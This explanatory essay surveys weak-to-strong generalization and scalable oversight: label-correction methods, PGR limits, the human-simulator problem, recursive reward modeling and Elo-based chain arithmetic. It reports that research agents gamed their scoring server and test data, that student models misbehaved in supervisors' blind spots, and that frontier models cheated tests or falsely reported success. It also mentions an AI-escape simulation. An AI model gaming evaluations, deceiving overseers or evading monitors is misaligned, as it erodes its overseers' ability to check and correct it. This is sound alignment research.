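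Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The whole run cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Each agent had its own workspace, could post findings to a shared forum, and could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow because it stopped them from running a small test before a full experiment.

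The true labels were not in the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit as often as they liked and see from each score how close they were to those labels. So the search for a good method relied on the true labels, even where the method itself trained the student only on weak labels. People overseeing an agent that is better than they are at a task don't have true labels to check against. They could still use a method found on tasks with known answers, provided it also works on tasks without known answers.

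### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' simple ideas, which reached a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the weak supervisor is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. Burns and colleagues had found that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the labels were very bad.

A method with a PGR of 0.78 tries to work out which of the supervisor's labels are wrong:

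1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two responses is better. Repeat the question in different wordings and with the responses swapped, and record how strongly and how consistently the model leans to one side.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on comparisons of different kinds, such as those where it is unsure or where the strong model leans the other way. There are no true labels to check against, so the method picks the error rates that best explain the labels the supervisor gave.
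3. Combine the strong model's opinion with the supervisor's label, using Bayes' rule, to get a corrected label.
4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels. Use its new predictions to improve the estimates, correct the labels again, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. On comparisons like this one, the method estimates that the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The chance that A is better is then

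(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 70%.

The supervisor's label of B lowers the estimated probability of A slightly from 80%, but the corrected label still favors A. This method gives the student's prediction more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable, while the confidence loss gives it the same weight on every example.

### Does it work anywhere else?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the best methods from the chat task on two new tasks, in which the strong model had to judge whether solutions to math and programming problems were correct. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. The top method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on math but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much less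 accurate on code.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and preference data. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was the label-correcting method above, which had scored 0.78. If the report is right, nobody has tried the 0.97 method on a production model.

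The gain may have been so small because Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the responses, which gave the method little to correct the supervisor's labels with. If the strong model gives A a 52% chance instead of 80%, the same calculation yields 38% for A, and the label stays with B. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that these preferences understated the model's knowledge because it had to choose A or B without reasoning first.

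In a follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026, the methods that agents found transferred better to larger models. The agents looked for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, and for each failure they found one that improved the target benchmark without making the model less capable. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those in the search. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Like the agents in the earlier study, they had a benchmark they could use to check whether they were succeeding.

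### The researchers' own oversight problem

The agents in the first experiment cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers. On the math task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak supervisor. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge programs by reading them, agents ran the programs instead. Others used the scoring server to learn about the test answers, or trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best.

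Patching the loopholes led to new ways of cheating. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

It could do so because people could still follow what the agents had done. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Reward modeling relies on the premise that work is easier to judge than to produce, and that premise held well enough here. The researchers expect it to weaken if developers reward such agents only for their scores, because the agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

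### Weak models as critics

A supervisor who can't label an answer reliably may still have something useful to say about it. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the login patch is safe could ask what else depended on the old timeout, and a strong model might find the flaw from that question alone. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests this idea by having a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises.

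In one test, the strong model had 14 billion parameters and the critic had 3.8 billion. The researchers counted how often at least one of sixteen attempts was correct. They also tried reusing harmful critiques, preferably ones that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

| Benchmark | No critique | Weak critiques | Harmful critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
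| Graduate-level science | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |

The strong model had no chance to revise its answers when it worked without a critic. On the instruction benchmark, it scored ten points higher even with harmful critiques than with none, so much of the gain probably came from the chance to revise. On the science questions, harmful critiques eliminated the gain, which suggests that the content of the critiques mattered.

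The researchers then trained strong models to answer the way they would after a good critique. Average accuracy on the instruction benchmark rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, with a smaller pair of models, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. An overseer without the right answers couldn't tell when accuracy peaked or filter the critiques as the researchers did.

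### Learning from a weak model's progress

Copying a weak teacher can make a strong student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's score on a math competition from 28.5% to 51.3%, but the student already scored 56.7%. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities at each step. This lowered the student's score to about 50%.

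Feng and colleagues then had the student learn from what had changed in the teacher. For each possible next word v (strictly, each token), the student's reward is

r(v) = log P_after(v) − log P_before(v),

where the two probabilities come from the small model after and before its reinforcement learning. Suppose that training raised the small model's chance of stopping to check a step from 10% to 20%, while the student already does so 40% of the time. Matching the teacher would pull the student down to 20%. The change in the teacher is positive (log 2, or about 0.69), so learning from the change makes the student check its steps even more often. With this method the student rose to 63.1%.

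The reward is reliable only where the small models are competent. If the student produces text to which both versions of the small model assign very low probability, the difference between the versions can be large but meaningless. Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward sometimes went with lower accuracy, so they limited how far the student could move from its starting point.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar contrast, between a better and a worse small model, and reports gains even when every source of supervision was weaker than the student. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the weak teacher a smaller role. The student learns by reinforcement learning from a program that checks its answers. If g is the update that the checker's verdicts call for, and d is the direction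 in which the weak teacher changed during its own training, the student's update becomes

g + λ(d · g)d.

The extra term enlarges the part of the update that lies along the teacher's direction. If g is zero, the expression is zero, so the teacher alone cannot move the student. Students reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with the checker alone, then kept improving beyond that level.

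A weak teacher therefore doesn't have to limit how good a strong student becomes. But in the experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, the teacher had learned from problems whose answers a program could check, so the program could identify with perfect reliability which changes were improvements. No program can check the login patch that reliably. If a small model learned from the reviewers' approvals instead, it would partly learn to write patches that look safe, and the strong student would learn to go further in that direction.

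### What a PGR below 1 leaves open

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling model is right 90% of the time and the student has a PGR of 0.97, the student is right 89.1% of the time. In judging 1,000 patches, it makes about 109 mistakes, nine more than the ceiling model. Nine scattered mistakes would hardly affect an agent that trains on the student's verdicts. But if the student approves nine patches because it always overlooks flaws like the one in the login patch, the agent can get patches with that kind of flaw approved every time.

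The two students have the same accuracy and the same PGR. Even a PGR of 1 means only that the student is as accurate as the ceiling model. The student and the ceiling model could each make 100 mistakes on entirely different patches.

The mistakes a student keeps depend partly on the mistakes its supervisor makes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) chooses a supervisor by what the student inherits from it, since an accurate supervisor can be a worse teacher than a less accurate one whose errors the student doesn't pick up. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data that share a bias, for instance because some groups are rare in both. Its remedy is a second round of training on the examples where the student is most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn when to trust the weak teacher, and warns that confidently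 wrong labels can make the student fail completely when the new data differ from the old.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* cites a worse case, from a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, in which strong models behaved well on questions the weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on those it did not. Such a model would pass a test written by the supervisor.

No one can calculate the PGR on tasks that people can't judge, which are the ones where an overseer would most like to know it, because both the ceiling and the test need true labels. A high PGR on other tasks is evidence only to the extent that the harder task resembles them. Even similar tasks can have very different PGRs: it fell from 0.94 on math to 0.47 on code, though both tasks consist of checking solutions.

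Finally, accuracy on a fixed test is an average over examples that nobody chose to fool the student. If the student is a reward model, training an agent against it favors outputs that it overrates, and so in effect selects examples that fool it. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but did not train an agent against them. They listed as an unsolved problem whether a reward model with a high PGR would survive such training. They also wrote that for high-stakes uses, strong benchmark results would not be enough without an understanding of when and why the methods work.

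## Why does weak-to-strong generalization work, and what do the experiments leave out?

Burns and colleagues gave the usual explanation for why a student can outdo its supervisor: a strong model already represents the task internally after pretraining, so the labels only have to identify which task is wanted. Similarly, an experienced programmer who sees a few hundred patches sorted into two piles can work out that one pile is meant for safe patches, even if some are in the wrong pile.

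### Evidence that the knowledge is already there

If this explanation is right, a model without enough pretraining shouldn't be able to outdo its supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during pretraining. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors and later ones succeeded, with an abrupt change in between.

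Yao and colleagues also proved a version of this in a simplified mathematical model. A student that starts from random weights can't learn a sufficiently hard concept, even from true labels. If pretraining has already brought the student close to the concept, training on weak labels moves it closer until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network type, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as 50 degrees away. They acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization can also happen without pretraining in some special settings.

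Burns and colleagues looked for the knowledge inside the strong model using a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes an answer as a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels were right 72% of the time. When they first trained the strong model on weak labels and then fitted the same kind of probe, it was right 78% of the time. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. So training on labels that contained errors made the correct answers easier for a linear probe to recover.

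*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a proof of how such pointing could work in a small neural network. Suppose the network's inputs have 10,000 dimensions, and pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a group of 100 dimensions without identifying it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the student then needs 100^1.5, or 1,000, weak labels, and this number doesn't depend on the 10,000 input dimensions. The student also keeps most of what it knew about other tasks. But the proof requires a supervisor that has already found almost exactly the right feature, and the supervisor's error limits how close the student can get to it. The proof therefore doesn't explain how a student could correct a supervisor that points to the wrong feature.

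### Which errors get through

*Accuracy Is Not Value* works out what a student inherits when it learns a weighted sum of fixed features. A small example shows the main result.

Let x be 1 for patches that touch the login code and −1 for the rest, and let z be 1 for long patches and −1 for short ones. All four combinations are equally common. Suppose the true danger of a patch is 3x, so length doesn't matter, but the supervisor gives it a score of 2x + 2z. The supervisor's error is

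(2x + 2z) − 3x = 2z − x,

and its average square is 4 + 1 = 5.

Now suppose the student has a feature for x but none for z. With plenty of labels, its best fit to the supervisor's scores is 2x, because the effect of length acts as random noise in the labels. Its error is 2x − 3x = −x, with an average square of 1. The student avoids the supervisor's mistake about length but repeats the mistake about login code.

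Another supervisor might give scores of x + z. Its error is z − 2x, which also has an average square of 5. But the student learns x from these scores, so its error is −2x, which has an average square of 4. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students that differ greatly in accuracy.

For students of this kind, the general rule is

gain = supervisor error the student can't represent − error the student would make even with true labels.

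Weak-to-strong training can leave the student with a larger error than its supervisor. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, students trained by supervisors with an average squared error of 5 end up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another.

You can't tell from the labels which case applies. If only length made patches dangerous, and the true score were 3z, the supervisor's scores would still be 2x + 2z and its squared error would still be 5. The student would again learn 2x, but its squared error would be 13. A limited number of true labels can settle whether a supervisor helps, but the paper proves that even unlimited unlabeled examples can't always do so.

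This kind of filtering also can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalization in very capable students, because a stronger model can usually represent more features. A student with a feature for length would learn 2x + 2z and copy its supervisor completely.

### Why more labels can hurt

A student that can copy its supervisor may still not do so if it has few labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student and a supervisor that are the same kind of linear model, trained the same way. If the model has 1,000 weights, 1,000 labels from the supervisor are normally enough to determine all of them, and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit, and training picks the set with the smallest weights. This can remove more of the supervisor's noise than of its useful signal.

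The student therefore beats its supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, enough to learn the task but not so many that it also learns the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same effect in language models. Beyond some point, extra labels from the teacher eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

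More labels can also help. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that, with enough labels, a student can become almost perfectly accurate even when its supervisor's labels are barely better than coin flips and the student could copy them exactly. With too few labels, the student's accuracy is also close to chance. The result depends on the student's features emphasizing the true answer more than the supervisor's features do. The supervisor's errors then spread thinly over many unimportant features, and with enough labels the student learns the true answer despite them.

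An overseer's mistakes may be systematic, and more labels don't remove a mistake that every reviewer makes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes a similar point in its own framework, where training on weak labels generally doesn't converge on the truth because the supervisor's bias remains in the data.

### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues checked how far their students imitated their supervisors. When the gap between the two was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all its training examples once. No examples had been repeated, so memorizing repeats couldn't explain the drop, and the researchers concluded that the student was learning the supervisor's errors. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

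The experiments also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. With plain training, the agreement rate was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions.

Larger students surprised the researchers by repeating fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty reproducing a smaller model's errors, at least from limited data. In tests with artificial supervisor errors, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

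That is encouraging for a supervisor whose mistakes look strange to the student. A human overseer may not have this advantage.

### People may be easier to imitate than small models

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments could make weak supervision look more effective than it will be when people supervise models more capable than themselves.

One difference from the experiments is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from huge amounts of human writing. GPT-4's pretraining did not train it in a comparable way to predict how a GPT-2-sized model gets chess puzzles wrong. In the patch example, a model that can predict human reviewers has a feature for z, the thing that misleads them, so it can learn their mistakes as easily as their correct judgments.

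The strong models had also probably already seen human-level answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones. Pretraining data contains plenty of simple science questions with correct answers, but no examples of people correctly judging work too difficult for any human to judge. A model might learn to judge such work through reinforcement learning, for example, and that ability could be harder to draw out.

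The researchers ran a small test of the second problem using images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from pictures without labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet, so a student doesn't need to have seen the answers during pretraining to outperform its supervisor, at least in image recognition. The test doesn't address whether models will imitate people.

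### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) centers on the difficulty of a model that imitates people too well. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it.

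To predict that video correctly, the system has to work out that someone will tamper with the camera. As in the informed oversight problem, it has information that would change people's minds but that the video doesn't show. If people could ask whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

The obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions on cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two things it might learn:

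- A **direct translator** finds what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

When the camera shows a fake picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports that it is there.

Training on the reviewers' labels can't favor the honest model. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 patches, get 950 right, and wrongly approve the other 50, which have flaws involving two files. An honest model that understands all the patches would disagree with the reviewers about those 50.

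| | Agrees where reviewers are right | Agrees where reviewers are wrong | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 50 |
| Human simulator | 950 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 0 |

Training that reduces disagreement with the reviewers' labels favors the simulator, and so does testing both models on new patches labeled by the same reviewers. If the company finds and removes the 50 bad labels, the two models score the same because they give the same answers wherever the reviewers are right, though they would still give different answers on the login patch.

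When the labels fit both the translator and the simulator, the outcome depends on which one training tends to find. Christiano and colleagues thought translating could plausibly be the most natural solution, since the system has already worked out the facts. They also considered training methods that would favor the translator, and for each one described a situation in which it could fail. By their deliberately strict standard, a method fails if they can construct one plausible counterexample, even an unlikely one. The argument therefore shows that good labels alone can't guarantee honesty, but not that real models will become simulators.

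The students that Burns and colleagues trained did not simulate their supervisors perfectly, or their PGR would have been 0. But those supervisors were small models, whose mistakes the students may have had trouble predicting.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different way to use what a model knows about its overseers. Developers vary the quality of oversight during training and teach the model to adjust its behavior to that quality. At deployment, they ask for the behavior an ideal evaluator would want. This might draw out knowledge that ordinary labels don't. But on questions that no available evaluator gets right, the model could still learn to imitate a somewhat better-informed person instead of reporting the truth.

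### Good behavior only where the supervisor can see

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students misbehave mainly on cases their supervisors don't understand. It gave each student two conflicting goals. A weak model's labels taught the student to prefer harmless replies, while the student also either got a reward for leaning toward harmful replies or trained on examples that favored helpfulness.

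The conflict made students fail on some cases they would otherwise have handled correctly. The "deception score" is the share of these failures that fall in the supervisor's blind spots, meaning cases that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing a case if, after training on true labels, it gives the right answer at least 75% probability. If the conflict causes 200 failures and 80 are in blind spots, the score is 80/200, or 0.4.

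With reward models, the scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model. The scores rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Part of that rise is automatic, because a stronger student has more knowledge that its supervisor lacks. But in the comparison the researchers plotted, the score grew faster than the share of cases where only the student had the relevant knowledge. They think stronger models are more prone to deceiving weaker ones.

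The experiment's results can be explained without deception. A supervisor gives unclear or wrong labels on cases it doesn't understand, so a competing goal has the most influence on those cases, whether or not the student is trying to hide anything. The researchers tried training only on labels that were correct and confident, which didn't lower the score, but this also left the student with no labels for the cases the supervisor doesn't understand. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of bad labels in a version without conflicting goals.

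An overseer faces the same practical problem either way. Suppose the coding agent learns from reviewers to write safe patches and also gets rewards for finishing quickly. If it becomes less careful mainly about flaws that involve two files, the reviewers will see no change in its work.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), a later test, found large differences between settings. It measured the share of a student's errors in which the student was confident and the supervisor was unsure, without adding a conflicting goal. Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, the share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%, and it was below 8% in six of them. The highest share came from using reinforcement learning for both models, but the same method produced a share of only 7.3% on the other dataset.

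The share was usually higher when the student's confidence varied more from case to case (correlation 0.93). Developers could perhaps use this variation as a warning sign. Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory because they had only eight data points and tested only Llama models.

### When both make the same mistake

A weak supervisor is most useful when it knows things that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. For yes-or-no questions, the basic formula is

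similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The researchers' full measure also accounts for the models' confidence.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less from supervisors that resembled them (correlation −0.85). Much of that correlation came from differences in accuracy between supervisor and student, and adjusting for them reduced it to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

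They also tested whether weak labels only bring out existing knowledge. They compared each student with a copy of the strong model trained on true labels:

| Supervisor | Strong model trained on true labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |

The top row supports the usual explanation, because the student was often right where its supervisor was wrong. The bottom row suggests that students also learned from their supervisors, since the students correctly answered many questions that the strong model missed even after training on true labels. Some of those correct answers may be luck, because two training runs of the same model are never identical. Still, weak labels seem to do more than draw out what the student already knows, and the ceiling in the PGR formula may be lower than what a student could reach by combining both models' knowledge.

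Shared mistakes also affect AI judges. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

In a comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were multiple-choice. If the trend continues, replacing a human supervisor with a capable AI model could leave the student fewer differences to learn from. If the supervisor and student both overlook flaws involving two files, they would agree that the login patch is safe. A method like the confidence loss, which lets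 the student overrule its supervisor, would then have nothing to correct.

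## Can a chain of small steps bridge a large gap?

Weak supervision often works less well when the agent is much more capable than the overseer. One response, called bootstrapping, is to cross the gap in small steps. People oversee a system slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, that system oversees a slightly more capable one, which then oversees the next.

Each overseer in the chain only has to be good enough to judge its immediate successor, and it can be a little weaker than that successor, so the people at the start never have to judge the system at the end. Amplification also proceeds in rounds, but the argument for it depends on the assisted overseer being more capable than the model in every round.

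### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed a version of this for work that people can't judge unaided:

1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modeling, on a task that the user can judge alone.
2. A₁ helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂. The user's assisted judgments train the reward model for A₂.
3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on.

Suppose A₂ writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take the user far too long, so A₁ summarizes the plot, checks the grammar, describes how the characters develop and comments on the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can tell whether A₁ does them well. The user splits up only the evaluation and lets A₂ write the novel by any method, whereas in amplification the person splits up the task itself.

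The user must be able to judge A₁'s work without help. After that, the user and the previous agent together must be able to judge the next agent's work, though neither needs to be able to do it. Leike and colleagues rely on their premise that work is easier to judge than to produce. They add that each helping agent's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. If reviewing a research paper took as much skill as writing one, the reviewer would be as hard to train as the author, and the recursion would never reach a task that a person could judge.

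The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. For the login patch, one helper might check the tests and another the speed of the code. If nobody checks what happens to old sessions, training can push the agent's handling of them in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split up an evaluation and another look for what the split leaves out.

It is unclear whether errors accumulate. A helper that learned from slightly wrong scores gives slightly wrong help, which could make the next agent worse still. Using several helpers, or training some to look for mistakes, might shrink the errors instead. If the errors stay within bounds and each round of reward modeling produces an aligned agent, then the whole series is aligned, by an induction like the one used for amplification. But with each level the user does a smaller share of the evaluation, and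 so has fewer chances to notice that one of these conditions has failed.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that a study by Saunders and colleagues had greatly increased his optimism about the method. In that study, a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. The result supports a single level of the recursion, on a task that people could already do reasonably well.

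### Small steps in chess

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping with their weak supervisors. They put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, rather than training the largest directly on the smallest model's labels. The smallest model labeled examples for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the largest.

The chain helped substantially on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy no longer leveled off as the gap grew. It brought only small gains in preliminary tests on the language tasks, and none in reward modeling.

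The researchers attribute this to chess being the only setting where a wider gap lowered the performance gap recovered (PGR). In the earlier chess example, the supervisor brought a medium-sized student to 40%, but brought a large student with a ceiling of 80% only to 42%. If the medium-sized student teaches the large one instead, and the PGR for this smaller gap is 0.5, the large student reaches 60%.

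In reward modeling, the PGR was low even for small gaps, and splitting a large gap into small steps can't make up for that. With a PGR of 0.1, one step took the student from 60% to 63% in the earlier example, and adding an intermediate model with a ceiling of 75% would raise the result only to about 64%.

*Trust Functions* describes a newer chain of chess models, running from 0.6 billion parameters to 14 billion. In one version, a small network used each teacher's internal activations to estimate how likely each move was to be correct, and passed on only the highest-scoring moves as labels.

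| Puzzles solved by the largest model | One step | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Filtered labels | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The unfiltered chain gained only one point. That fits the explanation from Burns and colleagues, because a single step had already given the largest student about 95% of the benefit of training on true labels. The filtered chain beat the 40.0% from training on the same number of true labels, apparently because the filter also chose examples that were better to learn from. But the filter had learned to recognize correct moves from puzzles with known answers, so something outside the chain was removing errors between steps. People overseeing work that nobody can judge might have nothing comparable.

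### The arithmetic of a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how likely a chain is to hold. They treat each step as a game between the overseer and the agent, and measure skill with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's score is O and the agent's is A, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

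An overseer whose score equals the agent's wins half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time, and one who is 400 points ahead wins 91%. A chain works only if the overseer wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Each model has a score for general ability and two scores for the game, one as overseer and one as agent. Skill at the game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further improvement is impossible, as it is in tic-tac-toe. The slope is the number of points of skill a model gains for each point of general ability. When both slopes are 1, a model improves equally in both roles as its general ability rises.

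Suppose both slopes are 1, and the final agent is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability but only 400 points above it in the game. An agent with the same general ability as the first overseer would then be 400 points behind it in the game. In other words, the task favors the overseer by 400 points. The result depends on how many equal steps divide the general gap:

| Steps | General gap per step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
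|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

The overseer is more likely to win when the step is smaller, but even an overseer with the same general ability as the agent loses 9% of the time in this setting. Every additional step therefore carries some risk, however small the gap it crosses. Beyond four steps, the added risk outweighs the benefit of making each step smaller.

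If both gaps are 400, the task favors neither side, and a single step again succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting it in two leaves the overseer 200 points behind in each game, so it wins each one 24% of the time and both only 6% of the time. The chain therefore does worse than the single step. Engels and colleagues prove that with slopes of 1, one step is always best when the two gaps are equal. Their calculations suggest that it is also best when the task favors the agent.

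So small steps help only on tasks that favor the overseer, and the size of that advantage can matter more than the number of steps. In the first example, four steps succeed 33% of the time. If the task favored the overseer by 800 points instead of 400, they would succeed 88% of the time. If the advantage started at 400 points but the overseer gained two points of skill for each point of general ability, four steps would succeed 66% of the time, because each new overseer would have a larger advantage than the last.

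Long chains need very reliable steps. For a chain of ten steps to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time, which requires the overseer to lead by 1,600 Elo points in every game. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear reactors, for which the US safety goal is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

### Four games

To estimate real slopes, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. In one, a judge decided a debate. The others were the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden culprit, a review of code for deliberately planted flaws, and a simulation in which a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping a company's control. For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps in each game, they estimated these success rates:

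| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games at least partly because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the others almost never wins.

In debate, Mafia and the escape simulation, the overseer gained more from general ability than the agent did, so longer chains worked better as the gap grew. In the code review, the agent gained more because stronger models completed the task more often. Reviewers caught the strong and weak models that completed it about equally often. The reviewers therefore had an advantage at low levels of ability that shrank as both sides improved. In this task, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

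The blog post about the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls quickly toward zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off near chance (50%). The post calls for tasks that favor the overseer more.

These rates are extrapolations. The strongest model in the experiments was only 274 points above the weakest, so no pair of players had a gap of 400. The researchers also didn't run a chain, but measured single games and multiplied the predicted results. Their general scores came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, so the scores reflect people's preferences as well as the models' abilities. The agents were instructed to deceive, and a model that had become deceptive in training might behave differently.

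### What a passed test proves

The formula assumes that a system that loses to its overseer becomes a trustworthy overseer. But a test covers only what the overseer thought to test. If one in ten systems that pass still has a flaw that ruins the chain, four steps in the first example would succeed 22% of the time instead of 33%, and three steps would be best, at 23%.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors grow or shrink. If one common factor decided every step, such as whether the tests measure honesty at all, the four steps would succeed or fail together, and the chain would work 76% of the time instead of 33%. But if the first agent passes a blind spot on to the systems it oversees, the later overseers will be worse than their scores indicate, and the chain will work less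 than 33% of the time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a chain in which each agent helps with safety research on its successor. Copies of agent N work with people to estimate the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy N+1, which then helps to assess N+2. The hope is that if the gap between each agent and the next is small, N will be capable of the research that N+1 requires.

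They argue that this can go badly wrong even if none of the agents is scheming. Researchers cannot safely test a very capable system by giving it the opportunity to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. People are often wrong about such questions, and training on human approval favors the errors that reviewers miss, as it does in reward modeling. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models already cut corners on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

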